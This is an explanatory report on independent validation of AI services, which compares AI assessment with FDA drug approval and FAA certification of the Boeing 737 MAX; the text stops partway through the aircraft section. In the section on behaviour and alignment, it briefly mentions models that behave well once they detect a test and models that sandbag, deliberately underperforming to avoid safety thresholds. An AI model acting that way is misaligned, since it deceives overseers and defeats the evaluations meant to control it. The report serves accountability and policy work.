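# Independent validation of AI services: why the builder should not be the checker, and how regulated sectors separate the two

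## Why the builder of a service should not be its only checker

Independent validation, also called third-party validation, is a check of a product or service by an organisation that neither built it nor is buying it. Drug agencies, aircraft regulators and accounting firms do this work. The practice is new in artificial intelligence. The companies that build AI models run most of the safety tests on them and decide which results to publish, usually in a document called a system card that accompanies a release.

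Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the leading developers still largely control what assessors examine, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public can read and how it is interpreted.

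In this report, the provider is the company that builds an AI service and offers it to users. The assessor is whoever checks the service from outside that company, called an auditor, evaluator or notified body depending on the industry.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, classifies them by who does the work. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

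Whether a check is first-party depends more on who controls the work than on who employs the checker. If a provider hires a consultant and directs the work, the check is still first-party. Regulators that protect consumers appear among the second-party examples because they act on behalf of users. Despite that label, a drug agency's review is third-party validation in the plain sense given above, because the agency neither makes nor buys the drug.

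People in AI use "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" inconsistently. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, "second-party" means contracted. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) applies the term to both the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of invited testers. One specialist told Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, that audit firms are the second party too (*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*). So a firm that an AI company pays to test its model may be called a first, second or third party, depending on who is talking. Who controls the work is usually more informative than the label.

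ISO/IEC also separate independence from impartiality, which people often treat as the same thing. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. Much of the trouble with outside checks arises because a checker can have the first without the second. An accounting firm, for example, may take no orders from its client but still want the client back next year, which makes it independent but not obviously impartial.

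### The whole service, and only for now

Users of an AI service interact with both a model, the trained network that turns input into output, and the system around it. That system includes the provider's instructions, filters on input and output, tools such as web search, memory of earlier sessions, rules that choose which model handles a request, and monitoring for abuse.

A sound test of one part can therefore mislead about the whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In what they call configuration drift, the model stays the same, but the provider turns on a new tool, loosens a filter or changes the routing for some users, so the old test result no longer describes the service in use. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm when other software lets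 it chain many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

Flaws in the software around the model are common enough to matter. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Stanford workshop that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen in AI systems. A test of the model alone would not cover most of those.

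The need for an outside check also depends on how a model is used, so a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants may need one only for the screening. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply to a defined service, in a stated version and for stated uses, and never to a company or a family of models in general. When the provider deploys an updated model, the assessor has to evaluate the service again.

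AI services are harder to assess than financial accounts or household appliances. A financial auditor examines a fixed set of books, and a toaster, as Fathom point out, generally behaves the same from one day to the next. An AI service can answer the same question differently on two tries, so a single trial is weak evidence, and a pass from last month may not cover today's version. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim about the past is true, for example that the provider ran a certain test and got a certain score. It defines validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A hospital choosing an AI service mostly wants validation, and with each update the old evidence gives less support for the new use.

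### Behaviour and alignment

An outside assessor can answer some questions about a service with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send queries and read the responses. For example, to find out whether the service will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in Portuguese, the assessor can ask it, several hundred times if necessary, and count how often it does.

Alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching, is harder to test because the test is itself a form of observation. A system that pursues the intended goal and one that behaves well because it has detected signs of a test can give identical answers. Brundage and colleagues also warn of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could to avoid triggering a safety threshold. More queries of the same kind will not necessarily expose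 either problem.

An assessor then needs other kinds of evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access that provide it. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs). With these, an assessor can mount stronger attacks, try to interpret what the network is computing, or retrain the model slightly to see what it will do once its refusals are gone. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation and the provider's own test results. These can show an assessor how the model came to behave as it does and where to aim the next test.

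Even years of full access would not prove that a service is aligned. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the doubts that would remain. An assessor with only query access can report how the service behaved under the conditions tried, but should probably not describe it as "aligned".

### The provider gains from a pass

A provider has usually spent a great deal on a model before the final safety tests, and competitors are close behind. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet the release date. Even if nobody lies, a slightly easier test or a generous reading of a borderline score is enough to do damage.

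*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug firms cannot approve their own drugs. The comparison is a good one, but companies do prepare their own accounts and drug firms do run trials of their own drugs. Someone else then judges the work. The comparison therefore supports taking the final verdict away from the builder, but it is not a reason to limit the builder's own testing.

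Nor does an outsider cure the problem if the outsider's income depends on the verdict. Take an invented case. An assessor has found a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the provider will take its business elsewhere, and the assessor will lose future fees worth R. If it grants a pass anyway, there is a chance p that the truth comes out, at a cost L in damages and lost clients. On money alone, the false pass pays when

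R > p × L

Suppose R is $2 million, p is 5% and L is $20 million. The expected cost of the false pass is $1 million, so the assessor comes out $1 million ahead by giving it. The assessor breaks even if p is 10%, and loses $2 million on average if p is 20%. Even with p at 5%, the incentive can be removed by having someone other than the provider choose and pay the assessor, which brings R close to zero. The assessor then gains almost nothing by pleasing the provider, so even a small risk of exposure is enough to deter a false pass.

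The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many assessors honest even when dishonesty would pay more. It also leaves out factors that weaken the incentive to be honest. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so if the assessor in the example is worth only $5 million, L is in effect $5 million, and p would have to exceed 40% before honesty paid. And if a service changes every few weeks, the assessor can say, when harm comes to light, that the fault arrived with a later version, which lowers p. The most direct way to raise p is a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the assessor's work to see whether the first report was true.

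### Buyers cannot see what they are getting

A bank that wants an AI service can try it for a few weeks, but the bank cannot see how the provider trained the model or what went wrong in tests the provider did not disclose. Public documents are a poor substitute because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely give the precise conditions of a test or let a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

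A careful provider spends more on safety than a careless one that makes much the same claims. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay extra for care, so the careful provider is likely to lose business or cut back on safety. Economists call this adverse selection. An outside check that buyers believe lets the careful provider show that its claims are true. It also saves a lot of duplicated effort, since otherwise every bank and hospital would have to investigate the same service separately, and most of them lack the staff and access to do it.

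Someone also has to check the assessors, because the same difficulty arises with them. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot really tell which assessors are competent. If buyers cannot distinguish a strict assessor from a lenient one, a provider with something to hide will pick the lenient one, whose certificate will look just as good.

### A team repeats its own blind spots

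Even a scrupulous provider with nothing to gain from a false pass has a reason to bring in an outside checker. People who build something together tend to share assumptions about how it will fail, and close-knit teams sometimes talk themselves out of their doubts. Internal teams can also lack the breadth to test a service for all its users. Longpre, who praises the companies' internal teams, estimated in 2025 that general-purpose AI systems reached about a billion people in tens of languages, and doubted that those teams had a fluent speaker of each.

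How much an outside checker adds depends on how many of the same faults it and the builder both miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 1,000 faults. The builder's tests miss 10%, or 100 faults. An outsider, with less time and less knowledge of the system, would miss 30%.

If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the outsider catches 70 of the 100 faults that the builder missed. The other 30 survive, which is 3% of the total (0.10 × 0.30). If the outsider shares all of the builder's blind spots, all 100 survive and the combined miss rate stays at 10%. Most real pairs presumably fall in between. For example, an outsider who misses 60 of the 100 brings the combined rate to 6%.

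An outside assessor's overall ability to find faults matters less than its ability to find the ones the builder missed. A fairly weak assessor with a different background can be more useful than a strong one who trained in the provider's own laboratory. This is a problem for AI, where there are few experts and many of them have worked at the leading companies or hold shares in them.

Assessors also use AI models as graders, and researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect correlation), compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)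 found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

None of these figures applies directly to the calculation above, because they come from forecasting and benchmark questions rather than safety faults, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. Still, they give an assessor good reason not to use a model from the company under examination as a grader, and not to treat three AI judges as three independent opinions.

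### The case for testing in-house

The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones.

Internal teams know the system because they were there when it was built. They can read its documentation without asking permission and test unfinished versions right away. An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a near-identical version of the model, and may still get a different result because a model's answers vary between runs. Some tests would expose trade secrets, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help people who want to break it. Good assessors are also scarce, and the work takes time and computing power.

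Independent checking also costs money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a check lasting from several weeks to a few months, at the lowest of their proposed levels of assurance, would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous examination with full access would cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford this, but a small company might not be able to, and probably should not have to for a modest product. Kalkar and colleagues, who argue for independent verification, accept that internal testing is sometimes enough.

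The invented figures from the last example support the Forum's main point. If the outsider's tests replaced the builder's, 30% of the faults would survive instead of 10%. Only using both can reduce that to 3%. Hardly anyone disputes this. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems, also describe auditing as an addition to internal safety work.

The Forum's case is weaker on secrecy and speed. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a company's own computers), under contracts and in controlled rooms. The internal team has the advantage in speed before release, but outsiders may have it afterwards. They are far more numerous, and *FLARE-AI* notes that they can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

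The main disagreement is about who decides when assessors are engaged and how deeply they look. In the Forum's account, developers decide, based on what they judge most useful. The Forum lists three jobs for assessors: confirming the developer's results, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplementing the internal team with expertise it lacks. That added expertise is valuable, but when outside biologists design a test for the developer's internal use and under its direction, ISO/IEC would call the result a first-party check. Such a check improves the developer's knowledge but gives a sceptical buyer little new reason to believe the developer.

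### Six questions to ask of any check

An outsider's involvement in testing does not show that the builder and the checker are separate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The paper also covers twelve African evaluation projects. In these, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them had at most partial independence.

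Six questions bring out where control lies, in AI or in any other industry.

| Question | What can happen if the provider decides |
|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The provider writes a test that it already passes. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | It shops around for a lenient one. |
| Who pays? | An honest fail costs the assessor future fees. |
| What may the assessor see? | The assessor judges the parts on show, perhaps in a version that users never get. |
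| Who controls publication? | Bad results stay private. |
| Who must act on the result? | The provider reads the report and releases the service anyway. |

When a company tests its own service and no law intervenes, the provider is the answer to all six questions. Most outside checks change only some of the answers, and the inequality for a false pass suggests what each change does. Who chooses the assessor and who pays largely determine R, the fees at stake. Access and publication affect p, since nobody can expose a false report without reading it, or test it against records they cannot see. The standard and the duty to act are not part of the inequality. Even an honest assessor can apply a weak standard, or fail a service that then stays on sale.

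## Drugs: the company runs the trials and a public agency judges them

In the United States, a company that develops a new drug runs and pays for its own trials, much as AI builders do most of the testing of their own systems. But the company cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has examined the results and approved it.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires the company to run tests, then uses the data to decide whether the company may take the next step. The power to require tests and the power to decide strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company tests more because the regulator is harder to convince than the company's own managers.

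### From the first dose to the pharmacy

The company first tests the drug on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects, but an ethics committee, usually at the hospital or university involved, must also approve it.

Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The FDA recommends three to five controlled trials for a new antidepressant, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry funds an estimated 70% of all trials.

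Before each trial enrols its first patient, the company writes a protocol that sets who can take part, the dose, the length of the trial and the main outcome. Without a protocol, a company could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever one looked best. If each outcome had a 5% chance of a false positive, and the outcomes were independent, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

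Companies often ask the FDA to comment on a trial's protocol before the trial starts. It is much easier to object to a weak test then, before anyone knows the result. The agency and the industry have drafted an agreement for 2028 to 2032 under which the FDA would give priority to protocols for pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence that a drug works (summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

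In many large trials, a safety board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in, while the company and the treating doctors don't know who is getting the drug. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is hurting people, or if it works so well that giving others a placebo would be wrong. The company usually appoints and pays the members, so their independence depends on rules about their other ties to the company and on keeping the interim results from its staff.

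When the trials are over, the company submits an application that includes data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians can use the patient data to rerun the company's analysis, treat dropouts differently, or check whether a good result came from a single hospital. Dropouts can matter a great deal. In the psychiatric trials that Oostrom studied, an average of 29% of patients in each treatment group dropped out. For a long time, as Carpenter and Ezell recount, European regulators accepted summaries of the trial data, but they later moved towards the American practice.

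Reanalyzing the data cannot reveal that a clinic invented its patients, so FDA inspectors visit some trial sites and compare the submitted data with the medical records. This is a back-check, as described in the previous section. Inspectors also visit factories, because a drug that worked in trials is of little use if the company cannot make it reliably.

If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its current form and lists the problems. The company can fix them, run another trial or give up. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, attributes the agency's strength to this control over market entry. By contrast, large technology companies can often treat fines as a routine business expense.

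Even good trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during the trials. The chance of seeing even one case is about 26%. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. After approval, the FDA therefore collects reports of side effects, searches insurance and medical records through a system called Sentinel, and can require further trials. It can also change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

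This last stage is the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A company has much less reason to finish this research quickly once the drug is earning money.

### A partial separation

The six questions have different answers for the trials and for the approval decision.

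| Question | Running the trials | Approving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company writes the protocol, often with advice from the FDA. | Congress and the FDA. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company picks the clinics and usually the safety board. | The FDA assigns its own staff, and the company cannot go elsewhere. |
| Who pays? | Mostly the company. | Taxpayers and the industry, through fees. |
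| What may the assessor see? | The safety board sees interim results for each treatment group. | The FDA sees the late-stage trials, data on each patient, and the sites it inspects. |
| Who controls publication? | The company and the journals. | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs. |
| Who must act on the result? | The company, though the FDA can halt a trial. | The company, which may not sell the drug without approval. |

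The company still decides which drugs to test and what to compare them with, and it may know things about a trial that the FDA never learns. How much these advantages matter depends on how companies use them.

### What doctors read and what the FDA saw

The FDA's reviews of approved drugs are public, so researchers can compare the trials the agency saw with those that doctors could read about. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They found 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's files and searched the medical journals for each trial.

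| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | n/a | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read every published report would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the full data, and the largest difference for a single drug was 69%.

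Turner's group could not tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA had the results, because a company must report all its Phase II and III trials to get a drug approved. So although the companies ran the trials themselves, the FDA got a much more accurate picture than journal readers did.

The FDA still approved all 12 drugs. This is more understandable given that the typical trial had only about 150 patients, and a trial that small can easily miss a modest benefit. But even when the agency sees every result, it still needs a standard for how large a benefit should be enough.

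When researchers requested the FDA's antidepressant trial data for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the agency's release left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing results on a drug company's website.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The improvement was uneven. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, both positive trials appeared in journals and all five negative ones stayed unpublished.

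### Does the maker's money change the result?

Evidence on the effects of industry sponsorship extends beyond antidepressants. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

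The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often.

These figures could have an innocent explanation, since companies may put their money into better drugs. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

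Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the method works. In trials with ties to its maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved enough to count as responding, compared with 31% on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the two gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was the sponsor. Oostrom defined "sponsor" broadly, including cases where an author had ties to the company, so the exact size of the effect is open to some argument. But the effect also appeared when Oostrom counted only closer ties.

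Oostrom then looked for the cause. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. Differences in these and other recorded features explained about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. A company could also have designed a trial to favor its drug in ways the data did not record.

Selective publication explained much more. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. Oostrom used the unpublished trials that had come to light to estimate what the missing ones would have shown. Adding these estimates cut the sponsorship effect by between 50% and 90%, depending on how many trials were missing. These figures are rough and assume that the missing results resemble those of the known unpublished trials.

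The effect was also smaller in trials after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial. Registration was probably not the only cause, since a 2007 law also required many trials to report their results. Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone for failing to report.

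Sponsorship may not have misled the FDA to the same degree. About 86% of the trial results in the sample came out after the drug already had approval. Oostrom estimates that properly discounting sponsored trials would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10%. That figure is probably too high if most of the bias comes from hiding trials, because the FDA also sees unpublished trials.

Letting a company run its own tests therefore seems to do less damage than letting it choose which ones to report. Selective reporting is also cheaper to fix. A public agency would need billions of dollars to run every drug trial itself, whereas requiring companies to register all trials and report all results costs relatively little, though the rule works only if someone enforces it.

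### Who pays the FDA

The FDA's independence is also open to question, because drug companies pay for most of its drug reviews. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when companies were waiting a long time for decisions on their applications. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to performance goals, according to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

Industry fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on reviewing prescription drugs in fiscal 2025, or 77%, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The share is lower for the agency as a whole, which also regulates food, tobacco and other products. All industry fees together make up $3.64 billion of its $7.07 billion budget for fiscal 2026, or about 52%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*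 (2026).

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FDA replies that the fees it charges companies are "not a fee for service". The fees go into a common pool, and a company owes its application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing* (2025) reports that an application with clinical data cost $4,682,003 in fiscal 2026. A company seeking US approval also cannot take its next application to a more lenient agency.

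The FDA aims to raise 80% of its fee money from yearly fees on drugs already approved, so it gains from approving a drug, but only slightly. In fiscal 2025 the yearly fee was roughly $400,000 per product, in a programme that collects more than $1.4 billion. A formula in the law also sets the target total for each year, so in later years an extra approved drug mostly lowers the fees for the others. For the FDA, R in the previous section's inequality, the income an assessor would lose by an honest refusal, is therefore close to zero.

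The industry as a whole has more leverage than any one applicant. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA cannot collect them without a new one. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates the terms with the companies. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the latest draft. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry representatives at a February 2026 session questioned why FDA payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. AI Now also objects that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

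Under the draft agreement, an outside contractor would study how to reduce "avoidable" refusals and missed deadlines. Companies whose factories fail an inspection could meet with the FDA to discuss how to fix the faults, and the FDA could extend its deadline by three months to let them do so. Patients may well benefit from both changes, since a good drug should not have to wait a year because of a repairable factory fault. Still, the companies are negotiating the budget and timetable of the agency that judges them, and few people would be comfortable with defendants doing the same with a court, even if they had no say in the verdicts.

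AI providers could likewise pay into a common fund when they submit a service, with someone other than the provider assigning the assessor. To avoid the FDA's problem, a legislature could set the fee without first negotiating the assessor's working methods with the companies.

### An FDA for AI?

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could take the licence away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime", and licensing proposals have since come up in Congress. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called AI licensing a recipe for technological stagnation.

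Carpenter and Ezell say approval regulation needs a regulator that can define the product, measure its risks, observe the companies and enforce limits. They doubt that the most advanced AI models yet meet these conditions. They take no position on whether approval regulation is worth its costs, even for drugs.

A drug is a particular molecule, and every pill is the same, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI service keeps changing, and other companies can modify the model too, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs a new approval. If every change required one, the regulator would never finish its reviews, but if few did, the approved version would soon be out of use.

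Measuring AI's risks is harder still. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know what to look for, how to measure it and roughly what it leads to. There are no comparable indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and nobody knows whether the list of possible harms is complete. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which covered bad scenarios but did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

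AI testers have one advantage over drug testers, since they can run a million queries for far less than a drug trial costs. Even that many queries may miss rare failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles a billion requests a day and fails dangerously once in 10 million requests. A test of a million queries would have about a 10% chance of finding the failure, which would then happen about 100 times a day in use. This calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but people who want to misuse an AI service look for prompts that work, a problem drug testers don't face with side effects. Some AI models might also behave better when they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

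A drug trial is hard to run in secret because the company needs permission from the FDA, clinics, doctors and hundreds of patients. An AI company can test a model overnight on its own computers, and if it dislikes the result, it can change the test and try again. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers may not even document some internal tests. The selective reporting that Turner and Oostrom found in medicine would therefore be easier in AI and harder to detect. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter.

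Limits on AI would also be difficult to enforce. A drug that fails its trials usually isn't sold and harms nobody, but a dangerous AI model can do harm without going on sale, for instance if someone steals it. A regulator might therefore need to intervene before the company trains the model. Training the largest models takes a lot of computing power, which makes it easier to detect. Smaller developers, modified models and companies abroad would be harder to control.

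Competition between countries does not always weaken standards. Europe used to regulate drugs more leniently than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe then tightened its rules. Many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

AI Now is more hopeful about approval for particular applications, which it considers a much better fit than general-purpose models. It does not endorse an FDA for AI, and it agrees that approving general-purpose models may be unworkable because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. A hospital tool that decides which patients to see first, for example, has a defined use, a known group of patients and countable outcomes. A regulator could demand a trial comparing the tool with existing practice. The evaluators would still need documentation of the underlying model and its training data.

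Such a trial would also have to show that the tool has benefits. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but in AI Now's view, AI policy has focused on harm and largely assumed the benefits. Customer satisfaction is not enough evidence of a benefit, because the customer is often not the person affected. An employer may be happy with software that rejects good applicants, because the employer never meets them.

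The two works differ on whether good measurement has to come before regulation. Carpenter and Ezell treat established tests as one condition that makes approval possible. AI Now points out that the FDA helped create those tests. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to AI Now's project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. By the same logic, waiting for a mature science of AI testing before starting to regulate could mean waiting for something that companies have little reason to pay for.

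The history of US drug regulation partly supports both sides. The 1906 drug law let the government act only against products already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that they work. At each stage the regulator asked for more as the science improved, and its demands helped advance the science. But much of the progress came from outside the regulator, in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and the whole process took most of a century.

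AI Now has the stronger argument for narrow applications, because the methods for testing them largely exist. For the most capable general models, a regulator could start with the parts of the drug system that do not require a reliable pass mark. It could require companies to register each safety test before running it, report every result, and give inspectors the underlying records. It could also have the power to stop a release, but at first use it only in clear cases.

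Carpenter and Ezell favour learning by experiment, but they see a danger in developing regulation step by step. Drug regulation advanced partly in response to disasters. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 Americans. The following year, Congress required drugs to undergo a safety review before sale. The worst harms from AI might be much harder to recover from than such disasters.

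## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FDA lets companies run their own drug trials, but its own staff decide whether to approve the drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, delegates part of the approval decision as well. Employees of Boeing and other manufacturers act on the agency's behalf and decide whether many parts of their own company's aircraft meet FAA rules.

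An aircraft needs several FAA certificates. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate confirms that the factory can build to that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. The fullest account of how this works at Boeing is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff on the committee wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report draws heavily on Boeing's internal documents, and other official inquiries reached similar conclusions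 about the FAA's oversight.

The FAA delegates certification work because it has too few people to check everything and because a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Regulators in other countries do the same. In principle, the company's staff approve routine, well-understood designs, while the FAA's engineers review anything new or critical to safety.

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were "authorised representatives" of the agency. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff by one official count, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. That is more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer.

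In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). That share was not unusual, since four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. So the amount of delegation cannot explain the failure by itself, and the choice of tasks matters more.

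The representatives' relationship with the FAA had also changed. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. It gave the authority to the company, so Boeing then appointed and managed its own representatives. Boeing managers and advisers passed information to the FAA, which spared the agency many enquiries but left its engineers with less direct contact with the representatives.

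### New engines on an old design

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and thought it had no time to design a new aeroplane, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. Because the FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, the MAX needed only an amended type certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken where FAA rules required smooth resistance.

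Boeing's answer was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a tanker for the US Air Force. That version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

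Boeing made the MAX version of MCAS more powerful during development. At first it could act only at high speed and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing's managers let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which made an assessment of the earlier design a poor guide to the new one.

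### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and some of its documents described the software as new. But in 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new would bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and an authorised representative approved the plan. For commercial reasons, Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

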